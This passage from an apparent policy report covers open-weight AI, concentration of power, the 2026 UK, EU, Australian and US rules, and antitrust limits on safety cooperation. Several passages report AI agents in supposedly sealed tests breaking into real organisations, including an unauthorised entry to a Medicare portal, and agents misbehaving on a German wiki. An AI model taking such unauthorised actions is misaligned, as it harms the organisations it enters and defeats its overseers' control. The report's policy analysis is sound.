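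Developers could fix many of these problems without publishing any weights. They could keep old versions available, and let researchers use the model without the software around it and see all its output probabilities. OpenAI offered something close to this with the original GPT-3. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that now lets users choose an exact version, promises to keep it available and gives assurances that it will do so. For most research, then, the scientific argument supports either open weights or a much better form of structured access. With open weights, a scientist can keep a copy and doesn't have to rely on the company's promise.

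### Independence from a supplier

The July letter's signatories also argue that open weights let businesses adapt a model to their needs without being locked into one provider. Even Toh and Jain accept that less dependence on a few providers is a real benefit.

Many people use this freedom. Hugging Face counted 151,448 published derivatives (copies that somebody has retrained, compressed or otherwise altered) of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the August 2026 report that Constellation Research quotes. That was 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models together, and people were adding about 200 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Neither figure measures how many derivatives people use for serious work.

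Open models have done less well at earning money. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that put open models at 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. This is partly because they are cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that, on a test of difficult science questions, open models offer the best results at low and middling prices, while the most accurate models are mostly closed.

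Many customers pay for closed models even when an open one would do. Nagle and Yue studied usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many different models. According to MIT Sloan's description of their work, customers could have saved 70%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of what the world spends on running AI models, so its customers may not be typical. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, finds that a 10% price cut goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Both results suggest that price matters little to many buyers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about the effect on the wider economy.

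Critics can fairly say that most organisations lack the hardware to run a large model, so they will rent it and depend on the company that provides it instead. But several companies can rent out the same open model, so a customer who falls out with one can move to another and keep using it. Nagle compares these companies to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux.

But customers still depend on the developer for the next version. Meta let people download its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. It signed the letter three months later. Existing copies of Llama still work, but they will fall further behind newer models. Developers that earn little from open models may be tempted to withhold the weights of new models, as Meta did.

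Users can also become locked into an open model, even if they own a copy of its weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a business that adapts one developer's AI model and can later switch to a rival's. As staff work with the first model, they learn how it behaves and where it fails, which makes staying cheaper than switching.

Xu and colleagues model what would happen if a government required full openness. In one scenario, the developer has been charging a low fee so that the business will use its model heavily and gain enough experience to stay. Full openness reveals information that also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, so the developer can no longer expect to keep its customer and raises its fee while it can. The business pays more and invests less in adapting the model, and everyone may be worse off overall. Xu and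 colleagues call this an "openness trap".

The trap arises only under certain conditions, and it can disappear if the business can apply its experience to other models. It is an argument against requiring openness, not against developers choosing it. Trivedi and Meysenburg propose making switching easier through open standards that let models work together and let users move between them. A developer can support such standards while keeping its weights private, so customers of a closed supplier can also gain some independence.

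### Concentration of power

The argument about power is the oldest of the four and the most political. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in reply to a proposal for safety standards and possible licences for frontier models. Many of the people behind the proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard (2023) starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service.

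People inside the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Anyone else who wanted power would have a strong reason to train their own model, for about $100 million, or steal one. Howard concludes that the rules would leave the technology with rich organisations and thieves, who might become more powerful than any state. A board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

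Howard would instead regulate how people use AI, especially in risky fields such as medicine, and make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He would let everyone have the models, because most people are not trying to cause harm and many would help defend against those who are. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic justified building powerful models by saying that nobody could study the risks properly without the best models. If so, researchers outside those companies need the best models too.

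Parts of the essay are out of date. Howard said there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. AI has advanced far faster than that forecast implied, so it is now riskier to wait before regulating. His worry about unequal access is also more serious, because the companies that control the best models now have much more powerful technology.

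Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, revived the argument in July 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he thinks fear of misuse is leading to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research and on what. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to make that decision.

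He also thinks concentration is bad for safety. "Safety is not secrecy," he writes. "Safety is error correction." Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. The best AI researchers can now do this at the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

Konwinski supports openness within limits. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and the most advanced models. Governments, charities and companies would fund it, though he admits that its budget could not match those of the largest developers. The commons would be closer to structured access than to publishing every model, except that researchers would not need a company's approval.

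Publishing weights may also spread less power than Howard hoped. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" because people need expensive hardware and skilled engineers to do much with them. Closed developers learn from how millions of people use their products, while the makers of open models rarely see how others use theirs. Tan and colleagues would add public funding and public institutions that run models for everyone.

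Open models have their own dominant suppliers. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. By March 2026, people had downloaded the main Chinese open models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied to the July letter three days after it appeared. According to the summary in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), he worried that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, and that people might use models for cyber or biological attacks. He also called for action against large-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on a rival model's answers, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

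The letter's signatories defend ordinary distillation as a long-established way to improve models, and would use the law only against unlawful copying. Each side has a commercial interest in its position. Anthropic sells access to closed models that competitors would like to copy. NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run open models, and OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping their own best models closed.

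A downloaded model gives people an alternative that no company can take away, which limits what the leading companies can demand of them. Defenders of open release can accept that it does not make a small business the equal of Google. Such an alternative matters more as AI becomes more important, and it is hard to provide in any other way.

Cooperation between developers and governments is weakest as a response to the argument about power. A cooperating group could meet much of the demand for outside checks by admitting examiners, and much of the demand from scientists by keeping fixed versions of models for them. Common standards could make it easier for customers to leave. But sharing test results and warnings among members wouldn't reduce their power over everyone else, and might increase it if they also agreed on who could use the best models. Admitting a government doesn't remove the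 problem, as American companies and British testers found in 2026 when the White House became involved in decisions about access. The group could give seats to universities, small companies and members of the public, but unless a law required this, existing members would decide whom to admit and could later change their minds.

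## The case for binding public rules

A law can give a public body the right to examine a model whether or not the developer agrees, and the power to punish a developer that conceals a dangerous failure. Most people who want binding rules don't oppose the existing cooperation, but they complain that a company can end it at any time and is most likely to do so when it has something serious to hide.

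The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) applies this argument to the United Kingdom. The country has a leading public testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on the safety of frontier AI. The committee calls the institute's work invaluable and says that voluntary cooperation made it possible. But the institute is not a regulator, and cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

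### What a tester without powers cannot do

The institute's access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House wanted American officials to see new models first. The institute had no legal right to see them, so it could only wait for the White House to change its mind. A British law would have only partly helped. It could have required the companies to submit their models before selling them in Britain, but if American officials had still objected, the companies would have had to defy one government or stay out of the British market.

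Voluntary disclosure was patchy too. Google confirmed its model's break-ins four months after they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after outsiders had found it. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face break-in. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements exist for such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments are still enough.

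Testers and companies usually settle their differences in private, so disagreement is harder to illustrate. Suppose the institute concludes that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, while the developer thinks its filters are good enough. The institute can warn ministers, but the developer can release the model anyway. The committee thinks that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. This argument would hold even if companies had excellent judgement, because nobody elected them to make that decision.

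Binding rules also change the incentives of competing companies. In the original two-company game, a company gained 1 by racing instead of taking care, whatever its rival did. A fine of more than 1 for racing would make taking care the better choice, and the company would no longer need to trust its rival.

However, this assumes that the regulator catches every company that races. If it catches only half, the fine must exceed 2. In general, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 1, so a regulator that knows little about what happens inside companies needs very large fines to deter them from racing.

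### The gaps in British law

Half of the ten gaps the committee identifies concern what the government can find out. It has no statutory power to access models and no independent check on companies' safety claims. Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before a release or report incidents afterwards, and employees who reveal dangers have too little protection. Britain also hasn't defined which harms are acceptable, so even a regulator with all this information would not know when to act.

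Another gap is the lack of controls on what developers do with a model before release. The break-ins of 2026 came from models that companies were testing, so a law that applied only to products on sale could have missed them.

The committee also wants a power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. If a closed model proves dangerous, a regulator can order its developer to switch it off, which largely ends the danger for everyone using it through the service. The same order would achieve little against an open-weight model, because people would already have copies. The regulator therefore has to decide before an open-weight release, when it has the least evidence about how people will use the model. If it is unsure about a closed model, it can allow the release and watch what happens.

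British law is also weakest against this kind of release. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond its reach, and the committee is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control. Parliament could regulate British businesses that use such a model, but it could not stop a company in China from putting it online. The committee accepts that no single approach is enough, so besides new regulation it proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can pursue when it presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

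Ministers have moved towards the committee's position but have not yet committed to its programme. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said that people must keep control of AI, that developers must report incidents rapidly, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and that AI should be a force for good. He called these principles the start of a conversation.

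Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. He also said that some people in the companies wanted governments to intervene. Byrne was less confident that the companies would accept the principles. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety. An evaluator that works by agreement may have to accept such redactions, whereas a law could specify what a company may remove.

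### Powers in force and powers promised

The European Union already has most of the powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

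The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can examine the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. So a company that disagrees with the public assessment of its model cannot simply release it in Europe and carry on.

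A recall under the Act does not reach weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the exemption covers the break-ins of 2026, in which models that were supposed to be in sealed tests attacked real organisations. The developers could call this research, and the Commission could reply that the tests had reached the real world.

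Australia decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), one recommendation was that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Misaligned behaviour means actions that go against what the developer or user intended. Such a duty would also cover models that misbehave without breaking into anything, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

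The planned law will apply to all frontier developers operating in Australia, and a new regulator will enforce it. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties. Companies will have to:

- secure their models both during development and once they are in use
- look for serious risks and keep them under control
- let independent evaluators test their models
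- tell the government quickly when a significant incident happens
- make their safety and security frameworks public
- revise how they work when the standards change

The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027. It has not yet decided which models will be covered or how large the penalties will be. Mills's list of duties does not include stopping a release when the regulator and the company disagree. The government has also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, but it has published no text.

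Some companies now also support binding rules. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for a law requiring governments to test "frontier-defining" models, those that advance the state of the art, before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Models that pose less risk would face less outside scrutiny.

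Microsoft also wants governments to limit AI that carries out AI research by itself, and to tighten those limits as the systems become more capable and independent. Legislators would give governments further powers in advance, in case other abilities became too dangerous for companies to control alone. A government would begin by asking for more information or tests. In severe cases, it could restrict a developer's access to computing power.

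The testing requirement would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it would probably cost Microsoft less. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but the argument about governments' expertise doesn't depend on who makes it.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States is a cautionary example of government testing. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In the opening section he rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the order looks modest on paper. Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* explains that officials had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered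 frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

Developers of these models could then join a voluntary framework. The government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order also rules out mandatory licences and required advance clearance, according to Mondaq's *White House issues executive order targeting frontier AI models*.

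Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created a licensing system anyway. He pointed out that within weeks of the signing, the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission for a wider release. Ball thought even the officials didn't know, and predicted they would refuse every request until they had a standard.

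Ball also describes three harms of such a system. Developers spend huge sums on training a model and recover much of the money in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. An open-ended delay uses up those months. It also prevents a company from improving its safeguards, because the company needs to see how large numbers of people use a model to learn where its filters are too strict or too weak. And if only a few approved organisations can use the best models, they are likely to be the ones that already have the most money and power. Konwinski makes a similar complaint about a "permissioned frontier", but in Ball's version the government controls access.

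A fixed delay that applies to every developer would do less commercial damage than an unpredictable one. If all frontier models wait 30 days, each company starts selling later but keeps roughly the same lead over its rivals. An unpredictable delay can hold back one company while another goes ahead.

The worst of Ball's predictions did not come true. By December 2026 the public could use newer models from both companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But the requirements remained unclear. In August the White House had no plans to publish its review framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Officials may have found a workable standard, or they may have become more relaxed. Outsiders, including companies planning their next release, can't tell which.

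Hess also reports that open-weight models from American companies were exempt from the review. The British committee wanted stronger safeguards for open-weight releases because nobody can undo them. The exemption may have made little difference in 2026, when the strongest American models were closed, but an American developer could use it to avoid review by publishing a powerful model's weights. The EU also exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless it considers them a systemic risk.

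### What published standards would fix

Supporters of binding rules can reply that Ball's criticism applies to secret and improvised rules. If a government published its requirements, a developer would know what to do before asking for permission, and could challenge a refusal that didn't follow them. A legislature would also have debated the requirements first. The American order failed in these respects because it was informal, so its failure supports passing a proper law.

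*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have federal agencies and national laboratories draw up a public scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. It is modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would check that companies complied.

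An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish the level of danger that triggers a review, the safeguards it expects, how long the review may take and how to appeal. Governments have some reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of the hacking skills that worry the National Security Agency might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test whose questions they had seen. Driving examiners similarly publish the rules of the road but not the route of the test.

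Regulators would still have to decide what to put in a public standard. Ball doubts that anyone yet knows how to write a good one, and warned in June that a standard issued the next day could be irrelevant by September. If so, the proposed hazard scale might be out of date by the time it appeared. Broad categories of danger should last longer than scores on particular tests, but inspectors still need tests to decide which category a model belongs in.

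Governments may also lack expert staff. Ball says that nobody he knew in the administration had experience of frontier AI. The government had recently hired someone with that experience to run its AI testing centre, but fired them within days. Britain, by contrast, had an expert institute with no powers. A good regulator needs both expertise and powers, and a law provides only the powers.

Ball himself proposes that private auditors, licensed by the government, check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to publish such frameworks. Private auditors could pay staff more than government agencies do and change their methods faster, and foreign governments might trust them more than they would trust a US agency. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with protection from some lawsuits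 or access to public contracts. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were circulating a draft bill similar to Ball's proposal.

Ball is therefore not opposed to binding rules, and disagrees with the British committee mainly about who should write the standards first. Ball would start with the companies' frameworks because the companies know most about the technology, and expects the auditors to develop better standards as they gain experience. Ball concedes that until then the auditors would mostly hold companies to their own promises. That would catch a company that broke its promises, but not one that promised too little. Microsoft suggests a compromise in which governments build on the industry's standards, such as those a body planned by the developers might produce, but keep the final say over what the law requires.

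Ball would also regulate the company as a whole, while many proposals focus on individual models. Training methods improve so quickly that a legal threshold based on computing power soon misses equally capable models trained with less. Models may eventually change every day as they learn from use, which would soon make a pre-release test out of date. And some of the greatest dangers may come from models a company uses only internally to build better ones. These arguments are strong for closed models, which the company continues to control, but release still matters most for open weights because it is the regulator's last chance to intervene.

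### Reporting without fear of punishment

A badly designed duty can make companies share less. No law specifically required Anthropic to search its test records in July 2026. If the company had faced a fine for each break-in it found, it would have had a reason not to look.

Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would have to report legally defined critical incidents. They would share weaknesses, near misses and early warnings through a protected channel, so that reporting a problem did not automatically expose them to punishment. Governments and companies would also work together to contain ongoing incidents.

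A regulator could go further and penalise concealing a failure more heavily than the failure itself. On its own, this would still reward companies for staying ignorant, since they cannot conceal what they have never found. The law would also have to require companies to keep records of their tests and search them for similar failures when a rival reports one.

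## The case against coordination among rivals, and competition law

Microsoft's proposed protected channel would let competitors warn one another about dangerous models. They could also use it to compare launch dates or agree not to outspend each other on safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Sceptics expect companies with this much money at stake to misuse it this way eventually. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is based on a similar concern. An agreement between rivals to limit what they sell can be illegal even if they believe it makes the public safer.

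### How agreements on safety can go wrong

Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler knew how to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than European law required, and they used technical meetings to agree not to compete by doing so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. In the two-company game, companies cut corners because they don't trust each other, but companies that do trust each other can also agree to cut corners, as these carmakers did. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing to run only the safety tests the law requires.

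A joint slowdown would also hurt customers, who get better and cheaper models when developers compete. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw bigger risks to competition in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If the leading developers all delayed their next models by six months, none would lose customers to the others, and all could keep charging for their old models.

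Agreed standards can hurt small companies even when every company has to meet them. Suppose a safety assessment costs $20 million per model. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the assessment, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The larger company might therefore prefer an expensive assessment to a cheap one that finds the same faults.

Companies can also capture the body that writes a standard. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its code, which many local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited people to join the association and vote against the change, and they won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1988.

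The Trump administration has accused AI companies of a similar motive. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, and that the administration called this "moat-digging". A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. The accusation fits a standard that is expensive to meet better than it fits a voluntary pause by the leaders, because smaller rivals could use the pause to catch up.

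A shared standard can also spread a mistake. Suppose three companies each have their own test for a certain danger, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose they all switch to one better test, with a 10% chance of missing the danger. The average number of companies that miss it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but the chance that all three miss it rises from 0.8% to 10%.

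Three different tests protect more people than one shared test if a company that finds a danger warns the others, but fewer if companies keep their findings to themselves. The real difference is probably smaller than in this example, because researchers at rival companies read the same papers and tend to overlook the same things. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026), a lawyer who supports cooperation, argues that joint testing would expose blind spots that only one company has. Joint testing could do this if companies also kept using their own tests.

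Coordination looks worst to people who think the danger is imaginary. Two days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, President Trump mocked the idea in a series of posts. He dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). If he is right, a joint slowdown would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. The objection is much weaker against sharing reports of flaws and incidents, because developers have reason to warn one another about break-ins like those of 2026 even if they expect nothing worse.

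### What American antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Felstead explains that they decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal in themselves, or "per se", so a court that finds one does not consider the companies' reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

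Either way, a violation requires an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model does not break this part of the law, even if its rivals then do the same.

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the worst agreements, and customers or rivals who lose money can sue for three times their loss. A company that expects to win may still avoid cooperating, because a trial is expensive and a defeat could be ruinous. Felstead thinks this fear prevents useful safety work that courts would probably allow.

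Courts have also limited what companies can argue in their defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that a restriction makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing makes them careless would come close to repeating the engineers' argument.

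Companies can break the law by exchanging information, even if they never promise each other anything. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another their latest prices on request. The market had few big sellers and their boxes were much alike, so each could use the information to avoid undercutting the others. The market for frontier models also has few big sellers, so prices, launch dates, computing budgets and the abilities of unreleased models are all sensitive. This is a problem for the case for cooperation, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's unreleased progress. Companies would take less legal risk by reporting that progress to an independent monitor than by telling each other.

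The Justice Department and the FTC used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal before he became FTC chairman, so Felstead thinks the agency might now agree to write new guidelines. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. Neither guidelines nor a favourable review would stop a customer or competitor from suing.

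### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, gives joint research more protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, anyone who sues successfully can recover only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The partners may also be able to recover their legal costs from someone who brings a bad case. Felstead notes that the Act covers experiments, tests of prototypes and exchanges of research information, so a well-drafted AI safety project could qualify.

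Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004, but the extension protects only the body, not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests, and allow appeals. A few frontier developers who wrote a standard among themselves might not qualify, which is a useful safeguard given what the steel-pipe makers did. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect companies that agreed to pause development together.

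### The European rules

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend an agreement if they show that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place. In principle this defence is available even when an agreement's purpose is to restrict competition, though it rarely succeeds. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. American developers that sell in Europe must follow these rules too, and Congress cannot exempt them.

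### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Suppose a developer discovers that a certain string of characters makes its own model and two rivals' models obey harmful commands. It sends the string to both rivals, and each company fixes its own product. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would be unlikely to find any harm to competition. American law already exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, and Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this exemption covers relevant AI research. The sender creates a risk if it also reveals its launch date, for example by mentioning that the fix will delay its next model by six weeks.

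**Adopting a common test.** Several companies might build a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, with each free to release its model whatever the score. This is joint research, so the 1984 Act could protect it. Testing one another's unreleased models is riskier, because each company would learn what the others were about to sell. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Companies could reduce the risk by having an outside body run the tests and give each company only its own results.

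**Adopting a common threshold for release.** Now suppose the companies promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on the weapons test until an outside expert has approved its safeguards. They are now limiting what they sell. Courts usually judge product standards by their effects, so the details matter. The companies' best defence is that customers cannot judge how safe a model is. A reliable threshold would give customers that information and help careful companies compete for their business. Unlike the engineers, the companies would argue that the restriction improves competition.

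This defence would be much weaker if nobody could show that a score of 60% was related to danger, or if the leaders' own models all scored 59%. If members persuaded cloud companies not to serve developers who rejected the threshold, a court might treat the arrangement as a boycott. The 1984 Act might not help either, because a threshold that keeps models off the market could count as a restriction on output. The companies would face less legal risk if an independent body published the threshold as a recommendation and each company decided separately whether to follow it.

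Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer would tell its rivals when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would pause development of that type of model until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful form of cooperation, but also that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the Sherman Act forbids. The court might then declare it illegal in itself, without considering the danger that prompted it.

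OpenAI's charter raises this problem by promising that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, which would create an agreement between them. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that OpenAI may never have to keep it.

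Companies that want an industry-wide pause can ask the government to order one. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. The steel-pipe makers could not rely on this protection because they had lobbied a private association. A government-ordered pause would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary one.

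### Keeping safety talks away from business decisions

The usual safeguard is to send rivals' safety reports to a small team that takes no part in commercial decisions, such as setting prices, planning launches or negotiating with customers. The team may pass on only what their colleagues need to fix the problem. Lawyers set the agenda for meetings with competitors and keep a record of them.

Separating safety work from launch decisions is harder at an AI developer than at many other companies, because the decision to release a model depends partly on safety results. If a rival finds a serious flaw, someone has to tell the managers who run the launch. The safety team can describe the flaw and the repair without naming the rival or revealing its plans, but there are so few frontier developers that managers may guess which one it was.

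An independent body can solve some of these problems by collecting reports, removing commercial details and passing on the rest. It could also publish any agreed standard, let small developers and customers help write it, and set a date for reviewing it. Companies should remain free to be stricter than the standard, whereas the German carmakers had agreed not to be. They should also be free to keep their own tests, so that one mistake doesn't spread to everyone. These measures would help little with a joint pause, because the pause itself restricts competition even if the companies exchange no sensitive information.

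### The exemption dispute of 2026

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines, Claims Journal reports. Lehane is probably right that the companies don't need a waiver to share flaw reports and use common tests, but his view is much harder to defend if they also want to agree on when to stop training.

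Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents it mainly as a way to stop foreign companies from copying American models through distillation. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of those groups, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good reason to clarify the law even if Lehane is right, since companies can use a doubtful legal risk to justify keeping quiet.

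The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more than distillation. Companies could share information and help one another with listed dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those dangers. Before doing so, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the danger and the restriction.

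The sponsors widened this second permission as they revised the text. In June, Representative Bob Latta's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), allowed companies to exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The senators' amendment of 13 July did the same (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill the senators introduced ten days later expressly lets companies "enter into agreements".

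Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. Those that received information would need internal controls, such as a separate safety team, to limit other uses of it. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed these tests. The court could also stop one made in good faith if the attorney general showed that it would probably increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

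Sceptics still have good reasons to object to the bill's rules on pauses. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department, but they would not have to wait for its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so a small competitor might never learn that the market leaders had made a deal. The bill also sets no time limit on pauses. In March, Felstead had proposed allowing joint pauses only through a process that was transparent, time-limited and open to review. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts covers information sharing but not agreements to delay. To prevent such abuses in those agreements, the bill would rely on the requirement that safety be almost their only purpose.

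Companies already have a good legal argument for sharing a flaw report or using a common test, and the bill would mostly give them a clearer one. It would make far more difference if they wanted to agree on a common threshold or a pause. The bill would not cover every safety problem, so ordinary antitrust law would still apply if, for example, companies shared a report that their models treated some job applicants unfairly.

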